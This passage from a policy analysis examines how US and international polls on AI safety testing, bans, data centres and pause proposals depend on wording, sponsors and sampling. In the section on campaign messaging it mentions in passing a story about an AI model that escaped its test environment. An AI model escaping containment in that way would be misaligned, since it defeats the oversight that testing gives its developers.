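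The first three results fit a single ranking, with standards first, the ban second and no regulation last. When the alternative was no regulation, 63 per cent chose the ban, but only 21 per cent chose it over standards. Voters need not have changed their minds about the ban between the two questions, because someone with this ranking would choose it over no regulation but prefer standards to it.

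The toplines show no smaller base for any of these questions, which suggests that every respondent answered all three. If so, the 63 per cent who chose the ban over no regulation must overlap with the 66 per cent who chose standards over the ban:

63 + 66 − 100 = 29

At least 29 per cent of respondents therefore chose the ban in one question and rejected it in the other. Supporters and opponents of a ban could each take an accurate headline from this survey, but readers of either headline would learn almost nothing about where a ban ranks. The AI Policy Institute's own report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), interprets the 63 per cent as mainly a rejection of having no regulation, which seems right.

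Questions that ask only for support or opposition have the same weakness, but it is harder to see. Respondents have to imagine what will happen if the policy fails, and they may imagine different things. In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. That condition is close to the ban's, though the threshold is higher. The question offered no alternative, so respondents could agree without giving anything up.

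One remedy is to offer respondents the full range of options at once. In another poll, described in the AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, voters chose among four approaches that ranged from pausing the technology to letting companies develop it freely. Eighty per cent picked mandated standards, which in this poll included a government board that had to certify a model before its release. A moderate option often gains support when it is presented between extremes, so this figure may also be slightly too high.

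The 78 per cent figure in the June survey does not measure support for testing, because the standards option does not mention a test. The question about required review comes closest to pre-deployment testing, and it drew a smaller majority. Among voters aged 18 to 34, only half preferred required review. That question also does not specify what happens to a model that does badly, so respondents could have pictured anything from a confidential report to a blocked release.

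### Data centres with and without rules

The institute used the same design to ask whether companies should be allowed to build data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, in the respondent's own community. When the alternative to a ban was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57 per cent preferred the ban. When the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to follow guardrails, support for the ban fell to 38 per cent, and 47 per cent chose the data centre. Both questions described the ban identically.

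This drop of 19 percentage points is less than half the drop for the ban on more powerful AI, perhaps because many people object to data centres for reasons that a safety standard for models would not address, such as noise and electricity costs. The guardrails in this question also included job protections such as retraining, so some people may have changed their answer because of those protections rather than safety.

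The institute's report mistakenly says that majorities of both parties, 72 per cent of Democrats and 76 per cent of Republicans, accept a local data centre with guardrails. Those figures come from a third pairing, in which the only alternative was an unregulated data centre. The report's own data show that when respondents could choose to have no data centre, Democrats split evenly at 44 per cent each, and 54 per cent of Republicans chose the regulated option.

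The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a different figure again because it offered respondents no rival policy. The centre, which is part of the University of Pennsylvania and describes its research as nonpartisan, asked a nationally representative panel whether they would support or oppose new data centres in their area. The results suggest that a poll's date can matter as much as its wording. Opposition rose from 49 per cent in February and March to 61 per cent in June and July. Most of the respondents were the same people both times, and the rise among them was about the same, so it probably reflects a real change of opinion.

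### What wording and sponsors change

Interest groups pay for many AI polls, and the AI Policy Institute wants the kind of rule its survey finds popular. It says its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached". The toplines only partly support this. The standards option lists bioweapons and loss of human control as harms it would prevent, and mentions no cost. The no-regulation option mentions none of the possible benefits, such as faster medical research. If the toplines follow the order of the questionnaire, respondents had also read about bioweapons in earlier questions.

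Other questions in the survey did give both sides. One described a bill in Congress that would require companies to run safety tests before releasing their most powerful systems, and included opponents' objection that this would slow innovation and give the government too much control. 

The bill drew 71 per cent support and 13 per cent opposition. A formal review process, again with objections stated, drew 65 per cent support. Testing by government experts, focused on national security, drew 59 per cent, the lowest of the eight questions on oversight.

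Support for the government's own tests was lower than for the bill in all groups, by 16 points among Democrats (56 per cent against 72), 13 among independents (56 against 69) and 7 among Republicans (65 against 72). Democrats may have been reluctant to hand testing to officials who worked for President Trump, but the two questions differed in several other ways, including who would run the tests.

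The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that promotes marriage and family life, also found broad support for safety testing. In May 2026 it asked 1,000 Americans about what it described as the White House's proposal to vet AI systems for safety. *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* reports that 82 per cent of voters were in favour and 4 per cent against. Support was 90 per cent among Trump voters and 79 per cent among Kamala Harris voters. When the think tank asked about safety evaluations without mentioning the White House, support was equal in the two groups.

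The choice of subject clearly reflects the sponsor's interest. The think tank asked whether evaluations should cover the well-being of children and families, which 87 per cent supported, and national security, which 88 per cent supported. It then urged the administration to widen its tests. The result may well be sound, but few respondents would say they oppose keeping children safe.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group for AI safeguards, polled Republican voters. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reports that 71 per cent wanted mandatory testing, 17 per cent wanted voluntary testing and 12 per cent would release models without testing. These figures add up to 100 per cent, so the poll seems to have left out people who were unsure. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 62 per cent of Republicans preferred required review, 24 per cent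 preferred voluntary review and the rest were unsure. Excluding the unsure respondents raises support for required review to 72 per cent, so the nine-point difference between the polls may come entirely from the answers each one offered.

Verasight, a survey company that paid for its own poll in June 2026, has a commercial interest in attracting attention but no evident stake in the rules. In its *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89 per cent of adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 11 per cent opposed it. Again, nobody was unsure. Among people with a view, support was similar for the testing bill in the AI Policy Institute's survey, at 85 per cent, and higher for the White House proposal, at 95 per cent. Support for the White House proposal may have been so high because the think tank's question seems to have given no argument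 against it.

Pollsters without a stake have found majorities similar in size to those in advocacy groups' polls, so the advocacy groups did not create their majorities through slanted wording. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reported on 1 October that a vast majority in a Quinnipiac University poll favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety benchmarks. The Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad, in *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, reports that 86 per cent supported the requirement even if it slowed development, and that 30 per cent wanted a pause.

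Gallup found in 2025 that 72 per cent of adults wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety. In the same survey, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly (Public Citizen, 2026). Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, founded to strengthen American competitiveness in AI, and which might be expected to prefer a less cautious public. Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for regulation, collected the figures for a memo on how popular regulation is.

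The most carefully sampled polls used less specific questions. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026 from a panel that NORC recruits by random selection. In that poll, 64 per cent said that AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly (summarised in Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Annenberg found in June and July that 68 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22 per cent about the right amount and 8 per cent too much. Neither result measures support for testing, since somebody could want slower development but think tests pointless, or be happy with the pace and still want tests.

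Sampling still matters for smaller groups. The AI Policy Institute reports that concern about AI rises with age, from 41 per cent of voters under 35 to 73 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Annenberg found younger adults more pessimistic, with 47 per cent of those under 30 expecting AI to harm the country, against 30 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Gallup (2026) also reports that young adults have become more sceptical of AI. But a Fox News poll that drew its sample at random from voter files found that younger voters saw regulation as less urgent, so the disagreement may not be due to the opt-in panel. A single poll is weak evidence of what young Americans think of AI, and weaker evidence of what they think of testing it.

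Campaigners also study which arguments work. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious (2026) tested messages on conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. It recommended a story that starts with familiar problems such as jobs, harm to children and data centres, moves on to an AI model that escaped its test environment, and only then raises catastrophic risks and government intervention. Messages like these may affect how people answer later polls.

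### Support after hearing both sides

People can say yes to AI testing without having thought about it, so the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland tries to get more considered answers by briefing respondents first. In July and August 2025 it surveyed 1,202 adults from opt-in panels. They read background material and arguments on both sides, rated how convincing each argument was, and then said whether they favoured each proposal. Experts from each side of the debate had reviewed the material.

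The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found 79 per cent in favour of the testing proposal and 20 per cent against. Its questionnaire shows that the 74 per cent figure, which is easy to mistake for support for testing, refers to a requirement that companies tell the government, on request, how they trained an AI program. A treaty against weapons that choose when to fire without a human decision also drew 74 per cent.

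Even the 79 per cent figure is for a proposal about programs that make important decisions about people, for example on loans, jobs, medical insurance or government benefits, rather than about frontier AI. The government or an approved third party would test whether such a program followed the law, protected data and avoided bias, and a program that failed could not go into general use. A voter might want this for mortgage software and have no opinion on testing whether a chatbot can help make a weapon.

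Within those limits, the support looks sturdy. Between 59 and 69 per cent of respondents found each of the five arguments against testing convincing, compared with 77 to 84 per cent for the arguments in favour, so many people must have found both sides persuasive and still supported testing. Support had hardly moved from 81 per cent in 2024, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The exercise cannot show whether the briefing changed anybody's mind, because the programme did not ask for respondents' views beforehand or compare the results with those of people who had no briefing.

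The programme also asked how acceptable the proposal was on a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable". Seventy per cent gave it 6 or more, 15 per cent gave it 5, and 15 per cent gave it less than 5. While 79 per cent favoured the rule, 85 per cent found it at least tolerable, and at least 5 per cent of respondents opposed the rule but still found it tolerable. Few other polls measure support and tolerance separately, though the difference could matter a good deal for a less popular rule.

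Support for testing does not seem to come from a lack of knowledge. In the Maryland survey, 93 per cent of people with postgraduate degrees favoured testing, compared with 75 per cent of those who had not gone beyond high school. Independents had heard the least about AI and were also the least supportive, with 63 per cent in favour. Support among people who know little may still be shallow.

Respondents' knowledge matters more when a question is specific. Verasight asked whether respondents trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a particular Anthropic model was safe. Fifty-six per cent said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, 30 per cent chose the government and 14 per cent chose Anthropic. The question concerned one dispute, so the 56 per cent partly reflects how many people had not followed the news. When asked who should have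 the final say in disagreements between government and companies in general, 35 per cent were unsure, 49 per cent chose the government and 16 per cent chose the companies.

### Agreement on caution, disagreement on who decides

Fox News found a similar division when it surveyed 1,001 registered voters in December 2025. Balara (2025) reports in *Voters say go slow on AI development* that 8 in 10 favoured careful development over racing ahead of countries like China. Asked who should oversee the technology, 28 per cent chose the tech industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation.

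The industry came first largely because the other responses were split. The three government answers together drew 61 per cent. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, almost the same share, 62 per cent, preferred standards led by the federal government, while 24 per cent preferred standards led by companies. The two questions are not equivalent, since someone who trusts their state government may not trust the federal one. Still, the results suggest that Americans agree more about wanting a public authority than about which one it should be.

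Questions that let people choose more than one regulator make companies look more popular. In Gallup's survey, 54 per cent said that the government should write the rules and 53 per cent that companies should work out a shared set, so some people evidently chose both. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a later Fox News survey in which 54 per cent wanted the tech industry to have a great deal of responsibility for addressing AI regulation and 51 per cent wanted the same of the federal government. But "responsibility" is ambiguous, since a voter might mean that companies should be in charge or that they should do the work and take the blame.

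The second meaning fits better with how little people trust the companies. In November 2025, the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress asked 2,257 likely voters whether they trusted AI companies to give safety enough priority, and 70 per cent expressed distrust while 12 per cent expressed trust (*National AI Toplines*, 2025). When Verasight asked about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry, 43 per cent of respondents thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9 per cent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, and a third did not know enough to say. Companies therefore cannot count on their endorsement of mandatory testing to make it more popular.

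Many Americans distrust companies on AI, and many also lack confidence in politicians. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23 per cent preferred the Democrats and 21 per cent the Republicans. When Annenberg asked in early 2026 whether the federal or state governments should lead on regulation, just over half chose the federal government, 15 per cent chose the states, and 33 per cent were unsure.

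The answers on state laws can also support opposite headlines. The AI Policy Institute found that 20 per cent of voters would let states set their own AI rules, 50 per cent would let them do so until Congress passes a federal law, and 16 per cent would bar them from regulating AI. The institute adds the first two groups and reports that 70 per cent want states to keep some authority. It would be equally accurate to add the 50 per cent to the last group instead and report that 66 per cent would accept an end to state regulation once a federal law exists.

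### The reasons these questions leave out

Most of the polls deal with one part of correctness, the belief that AI is dangerous enough to need rules. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) links that belief to opinions on regulation. Among people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very negative, 83 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 43 per cent of those who expected a very positive effect. Worry may matter more here than it did for climate policies, because Americans still disagree about whether AI will do harm. However, the link is only a correlation, and it concerns regulation in general.

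The other part of correctness is whether testing would work, and pollsters almost never ask about it. The closest evidence comes from the Maryland survey, where respondents judged an argument that companies should have to disclose their training data because tests look only at a program's outputs, cannot cover every possible one, and so will miss some problems. Seventy-eight per cent found this convincing, about the same share as favoured testing. Many respondents apparently think an imperfect test is better than none, though nobody asked them how many dangerous models a test would have to miss before they changed their minds.

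Questions about who should regulate and whose motives to trust bear on fairness because they concern who makes and applies the rule. In Maryland, the argument against testing that convinced the most people (69 per cent) was that federal officials could slip their own political values into the tests. This worry is partly about fairness and partly about whether the tests would make the programs worse. The polls did not include questions on whether small developers should be exempt, whether a company should be able to appeal, or whether military systems should face the same tests. People who agree on mandatory testing might still disagree about any of these.

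The polls measure self-interest less than other reasons for respondents' views. When Quinnipiac and Gallup included a downside in their questions, it was slower development, which would harm the country or the industry and only indirectly the respondent. One Maryland argument mentioned that businesses would pass the cost of testing on to consumers, but it combined this with several other objections, so its 60 per cent rating is little evidence of how respondents view higher prices.

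Asking people directly about a delay would be more informative than comparing groups with more or less to lose from one. In Annenberg's summer survey, 63 per cent of heavy AI users, who have more to lose, said that the government had done too little, compared with 71 per cent of people who had not used AI in the past month. The groups are small enough that this gap could be chance. Heavy users are also more optimistic about AI, so even a real gap might reflect how dangerous they think it is rather than how much a delay would inconvenience them.

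People can also support a rule out of self-interest. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes a truck driver from Minnesota whose main concern is that self-driving trucks will take his job. Somebody in his position might support anything that slows AI down, whether or not it makes a model safer. In the AP-NORC poll he took part in, about as many adults wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control, so support for testing could come from either wish.

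Pollsters could ask directly about testing delays that might affect people personally. Annenberg asked about thirteen areas of life in its two 2026 surveys, and medical research was the only one where more people expected AI to do good than harm, by 57 to 16 per cent. Pollsters could ask whether a model that might help find new treatments should wait another six months for safety tests, then put the same question to people who have a relative with an incurable disease.

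## A seven-country experiment on AI rules

In December 2025, two political scientists at Swedish universities ran a conjoint experiment on AI rules, and they published the results in July 2026. They surveyed 14,239 adults, about 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between policy packages whose parts varied at random. This makes it easier to tell which parts people like than in a typical poll, which asks about one policy at a time. All the respondents belonged to online panels, and the survey company weighted their answers by age, gender and education.

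### How the choices worked

Each proposal specified what the rules were for, who would write them, and whether they would be national or international. Each of these three features had two possible values, and a computer picked between them at random. Respondents saw two proposals like these side by side.

| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protect people from harm by AI | Promote innovation in AI |
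| Who writes the rules | Technology companies | Government |
| Level | National | International |

Respondents said which proposal in each pair they preferred and rated their support for both from 1 to 7. Each respondent judged nine pairs, three each about AI at work, in policing and in warfare. A single choice cannot show whether someone who picks Proposal 1 cares about safety, trusts companies or wants national rules. Across all the pairs, however, safety and innovation proposals came from governments about equally often and were international about equally often, so the effects of those two features cancel out when we compare safety with innovation.

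The main result for each feature is its marginal mean:

marginal mean = times people chose a proposal with the feature ÷ times they saw one

If people ignored a feature, its marginal mean would be 50 per cent. The marginal mean was about 56 per cent for safety and 44 per cent for innovation, a gap of 12.5 percentage points.

This understates how often safety won a direct contest. In about 43 per cent of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so respondents had to choose one and reject the other whatever they thought of safety. Those pairs pull the marginal mean towards 50. If *w* is the percentage of direct contests that safety won, then

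56.3 = 0.43 × 50 + 0.57 × *w*

and *w* comes to about 61. So safety beat innovation about three times in five, a much narrower margin than in the US polls where the alternative to safety standards was no regulation.

### A modest preference for safety

The other two features mattered much less. Government rules beat company rules by 2.9 points, and international rules beat national ones by the same margin, about a quarter of the gap for safety. The estimates imply that people would choose even the least popular kind of safety proposal, written by companies for one country, 53 per cent of the time. The most popular kind of innovation proposal, written by governments and agreed internationally, would get 47 per cent.

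The preference for government rules may be even weaker than it looks. Respondents saw the three areas in random order, and the preference was 3 to 4 points stronger in the second and third areas they saw than in the first, where the implied gap was less than one point. Perhaps people cared more about who writes the rules once they had thought about it, or they settled into a habit. They also chose whichever proposal came first 56 per cent of the time. Random assignment stops this tendency from biasing the results, but the tendency suggests that many people did not feel strongly about their choices.

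The ratings were also close together: on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, the least popular combination averaged about 4.5 and the most popular about 4.8. The researchers argue that several major powers regulate AI in ways their citizens don't want, and that rules closer to public preferences would last longer. The first claim fairly describes what people would choose, but they might well tolerate even the least popular combination, since its average rating was above neutral. The second claim depends on earlier research into legitimacy, because the survey did not measure whether anyone would protest against a rule or disobey it.

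Preferences also varied by area. For AI at work, respondents cared little whether governments or companies wrote the rules, a gap of 0.6 points. The gap was 4.6 points for policing and 3.4 for warfare. People most wanted international rules for warfare, by 5.0 points, which makes sense because a country that limits its own weapons gains little if its enemies do not.

### Differences between countries

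The gap averages 12.5 points but varies widely between countries. In the table, a negative number means that respondents leaned the other way, and an asterisk marks a gap too small to distinguish from zero at the 5 per cent level.

| Country | Safety over innovation (points) | Government over companies (points) | International over national (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
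| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |

Chinese respondents showed only a weak preference for safety, but they agreed more strongly than those in any other country that AI needs regulating, with an average of 5.6 out of 7. Their choices depended on who would write the rules. They may trust the state to look after safety whatever a proposal's stated purpose, or they may be reluctant to choose companies over the government in a survey.

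India's small gap may partly reflect careless answers. More than half of the Indian respondents failed a question that checked whether they were reading the instructions, compared with 31 per cent in China. Random answers shrink every gap towards zero. The Indian sample also had few people with little education, so the weighting counted some respondents up to 17 times, which makes the estimates less certain. Without weights, the preference for safety becomes statistically significant in both India and China.

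Brazil's slight lean towards self-regulation comes from the questions about work. Respondents in Brazil and South Africa preferred company rules for AI at work, but not in policing or warfare. In most countries, people trusted technology companies more than their government, especially in South Africa and India, which may help explain South Africa's result.

Other surveys support some of these findings. In 2025, YouGov's *European Political Monthly* reported that between 55 and 73 per cent of people in seven EU countries, including Germany, put effective regulation ahead of encouraging AI development. That year, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, surveyed 6,961 people in six countries, including Brazil, South Africa and the United States, and concluded that citizens do not want AI rules weakened.

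The evidence on international rules is more mixed. *AI anxiety* (Combs, 2025) describes a Pew Research Center poll in 25 countries in which people tended to trust their own country to regulate AI more than the EU, the United States or China. This is compatible with the experiment, because someone can want an agreement among many countries without wanting a foreign power to write their rules.

### Who cares most about safety

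Before making their choices, respondents said whether they saw AI as a risk or an opportunity for society and how predictable they thought its consequences were. The safety gap was substantially larger among people who saw AI as a risk than among those who saw it as an opportunity. It was also larger among people who found the consequences unpredictable.

Both results are consistent with correctness, since a danger would warrant a safety rule. They are weaker evidence than the main result, though, because the computer randomly assigned the proposals but not respondents' beliefs. Chinese respondents were the most optimistic about AI and had the smallest safety gap, so comparing optimists with pessimists across all seven countries partly compares China with the other six.

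People who saw AI as a risk also supported regulation in general more than those who saw it as an opportunity, scoring 0.63 points higher on the seven-point scale after allowing for country, age, education and several other characteristics. A high income or a high level of education made a similar difference. Together, these factors explained only 15 per cent of the variation in support, far less than in the climate survey, which had asked people what each policy would do.

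Left–right ideology did not strongly predict people's preferences. The researchers had expected people on the left to prefer government rules more strongly, but found only a modest difference. Their measure covered income equality, public ownership and the state's duty to provide for people. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), who also placed people on a scale from libertarian to authoritarian, report that political orientation shapes views of AI in Britain. In the United States, *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* identifies individualism and egalitarianism as important influences. The weak result may therefore hold only for economic ideology. The meanings of "left" and "right" may also vary too much across the seven countries for a pooled comparison to show much.

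Trust in the rule-maker was more clearly connected with who people wanted to write the rules. Respondents who trusted their government had a stronger preference for government rules. Those who trusted technology companies had a weaker preference, but still slightly favoured government. This bears on fairness, although people may also trust an institution because they think it is competent, which is closer to correctness.

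The researchers compared people who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job with people who had none of these. The safety gap was 8.5 points smaller in the first group, which would fit self-interest if they stood to gain from AI. But their preference for government over companies was 8.6 points stronger, which is harder to explain as a wish to keep AI profitable. The first group probably also includes many people from India and China, where the samples had the largest shares of high earners, so some of the difference may be due to country rather than class.

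### What "personally affected" measures

The most direct question about self-interest was whether AI would affect respondents personally for better or worse, which they answered separately for work, policing and warfare. In all three areas, those who expected to be worse off preferred safety more strongly.

This result probably mostly reflects how dangerous respondents think AI is, because someone who thinks AI is dangerous in general is likely to expect it to harm them too. Self-interest is another possible explanation, since someone who expects AI to take their job would benefit from a rule that protects workers, but respondents were asked about the effects of AI, not of the rule. The warfare result supports the first explanation, since few respondents can have had anything as definite as a job or a wage in mind.

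The two explanations make different predictions about people who expect AI to affect them and society differently. If self-interest matters, someone who thinks AI is good for society but bad for them should still favour safety. If perceived danger matters, so should someone who expects to benefit from AI but thinks it will harm others. Some people do hold such mixed views. According to Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, more people worry about AI's effect on employment overall than on their own livelihoods. The experiment's questions would allow this comparison, but the published analysis treats each belief separately. It also leaves out people who expected no personal effect, because they skipped the question about whether the effect would be good or bad. Their choices would have shown how much people care about safety when they think they have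 nothing at stake.

In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, which covers 3,524 US adults, perceived benefit influenced people's attitudes to using AI but not to governing it. If the benefits they had in mind were partly their own, this is some reason to doubt that self-interest did much to shape their views on rules.

An earlier experiment varied respondents' personal stake directly. Ehret (2022), in *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, showed 932 people in five countries pairs of algorithms and asked which one the authorities should prohibit. One feature was the risk that the algorithm would put the respondent, and people like them, out of work. Others included whether it created jobs, took personal data without consent or discriminated. The table gives the percentage-point change in the chance that respondents chose to ban an algorithm.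 An asterisk marks results that are not significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Feature of the algorithm | Germany | UK | Chile | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May cost you your job | +15 | +11 | +11 | +7 | +7 |
| Creates jobs | −13 | −14 | −9 | −13 | −7* |
| Takes data without consent | +22 | +14 | −3* | +9* | +8 |
| Discriminates | +17 | +10 | +9 | +4* | +2* |

The risk of unemployment for respondents and "others like" them clearly mattered in every country. New jobs for society as a whole had an effect of about the same size, so people were not thinking only of themselves. In Germany and the UK, taking data without consent had a larger effect than the risk of unemployment.

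The differences between countries resemble those in the later experiment. Germans and Britons reacted more strongly to privacy violations and discrimination than Chinese and Indian respondents, while reactions to job creation were similar everywhere. Because two studies six years apart found a similar pattern, the later result is less likely to be a quirk of its panels. Still, Ehret had fewer than 200 respondents per country on average, and his Indian sample was mostly urban, educated and male.

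### From workplaces and weapons to frontier models

Neither experiment asked about frontier AI. In the seven-country study, the introductions to the questions described job losses for work, bias and loss of privacy for policing, and arms races and weapons that act without human oversight for warfare. Respondents who chose "safety" were probably thinking of these harms. Someone who wants protection from automated layoffs may have no view on whether a laboratory should test a model's ability to design a virus.

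*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a more relevant US survey by the research organisation RAND. In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 adults about AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. On a ten-point scale, 78 per cent rated the importance of monitoring such systems at 6 or more, and 48 per cent gave it a 10. When asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate the systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above". Among those who chose an arrangement, more than half picked a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business.

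That is a more favourable view of international bodies than Americans showed in the experiment, where they were indifferent between national and international rules. The difference may be due to the subject or the wording, since running a system is not the same as regulating it. Sargent and colleagues also found that people who thought monitoring more important were more likely to choose a multinational partnership. Each extra point on the ten-point scale was associated with about 23 per cent higher odds of choosing one over "none of the above". These people often also wanted the United States to lead in AI, so national rivalry need not rule out support for shared oversight.

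The seven-country experiment also left out most of what would distinguish the three reasons. Every safety proposal promised to strengthen safety but didn't indicate whether it would succeed, so the results cover correctness only as it concerns the goal. The choice between governments and companies touches on fairness, but no proposal exempted small firms or placed more of the burden on some countries. Respondents who chose safety gave up some innovation in the abstract, but no proposal made them wait longer for a product or pay more for it.

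More detailed experiments are possible. One on self-driving cars in the United States, Japan and Germany varied six parts of the rules, including official oversight and legal liability. A similar experiment on frontier AI could vary how many dangerous models a test catches, whether military laboratories have to take it, and how long it delays a release.

### Differences within countries

National averages can hide groups with quite different preferences. Lünich and Starke, reviewing surveys from many countries, describe the public as ambivalent about AI governance and unevenly aware of it. They find that experts and the people most affected often disagree with everyone else. They also criticise the research for concentrating on Europe and North America, a gap that the seven-country experiment partly fills.

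Hermanns et al. looked for such groups among 292 participants in the EU and the United States, and identified four:

- "Apprehensive Aspirationals" know a good deal about technology but are sceptical of AI and want strong safeguards.
- "Confident Champions" are financially secure, trusting and optimistic about AI.
- "Traditional Timids" are older, know less about AI and are wary of it.
- "Permissive Pragmatists" are moderately enthusiastic and oppose extensive government intervention.

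EU participants put more weight on precaution and fairness, while Americans put more on competence and performance. But people's knowledge of AI, confidence in their own abilities and social position shaped which group they belonged to more than geography did. This need not conflict with the large national differences in the experiment, since its widest gaps were between China or India and the Western countries.

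Members of all four groups care both about fair procedures, safeguards and accountability and about whether the rules work and leave room for innovation, though in different proportions. Asking people whether correctness or fairness matters more may therefore force a choice that many of them do not make. The study averaged only about 73 participants per group, too few to show how common each outlook is in either region.

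## The 2023 pause letter and the 2026 pause bill

In a March 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause voluntarily. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill in September 2026 that would legally require them to pause. In polls, about six in ten Americans backed the letter's request, and more than two-thirds backed an early description of the bill. But no leading laboratory announced a pause in response to the letter, and the bill has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress.

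### What the letter asked and what the laboratories answered

The institute wanted the six-month pause to be public and verifiable and to cover every major developer. Laboratories would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. If companies did not agree quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 30,000 people signed the letter, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk.

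Signing the 2023 letter committed nobody to much, since hardly any of the signatories were in charge of training a system more powerful than GPT-4. The biologists who called for the 1974 moratorium, by contrast, had put off their own experiments. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, in July 2023, within the six months proposed for the pause. This did not breach the letter's terms, because a new company had plenty of work to do before it could train a system that powerful.

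Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April 2023 that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He also said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. If so, OpenAI was for a while doing roughly what the letter asked, though it had not agreed to the request. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, said he saw no way to make a pause effective without government involvement.

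Executives also pointed to foreign rivals. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* quotes Altman as saying that people in liberal democracies should "cheer on the success of OpenAI" rather than that of authoritarian governments. Brad Smith of Microsoft argued that slowing down would let China race ahead.

Both Pichai's answer and the argument about China concern what others would do, and the letter didn't adequately address either. It gave companies no way to check that their rivals had stopped, and it set no penalty for those that hadn't. No funder backed it the way the National Institutes of Health had backed the DNA guidelines. A company that stopped alone would have put itself at a disadvantage while the others went on creating most of the danger.

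The refusals therefore don't show that the laboratories thought the danger was imaginary. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement didn't require them to do anything, so signing it is also weak evidence of what they believed.

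Some executives have since offered to pause or slow down if others do. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. In February Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he was in favour of trying to slow down if other countries did the same. Such an offer requires nothing of a company until others meet the condition, but it gives outsiders something to hold the company to.

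### How the public took the idea in 2023

Roussel and colleagues put support for the six-month pause at about 60 per cent, citing the Future of Life Institute itself. They also cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. If both figures describe the same public, at least 17 per cent wanted a pause without being concerned about extinction (60 + 57 − 100). Those people may have been thinking of jobs or misinformation, or may have seen no harm in waiting.

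In a YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute that summer, 72 per cent of respondents favoured slowing AI down and 8 per cent favoured speeding it up. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the results seemed to show a gap between elite and popular opinion. Respondents who wanted slower development did not necessarily want it to stop.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) measured support for slowing and for banning in the same people, using a survey of 1,099 US adults from May to July 2023. Respondents were recruited to match the population on age, education, income and other characteristics. They rated their agreement with six statements from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

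| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Support for public campaigns to slow AI development | 4.88 |
| Support for government regulation that slows it | 4.90 |
| Opposition to government regulation that slows it | 3.40 |
| Support for a ban on general AI smarter than humans | 4.66 |
| Support for a global ban on data centres big enough to train such AI | 4.64 |
| Support for a global ban on developing sentient AI | 4.82 |

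With the third statement reverse-scored, the average is 4.79 for slowing and 4.71 for banning. It's odd that people rated a global ban on a class of buildings about the same as a publicity campaign, which is far less drastic. Many respondents were probably expressing a general wish for caution rather than comparing policies, and none of the statements mentioned drawbacks or alternatives.

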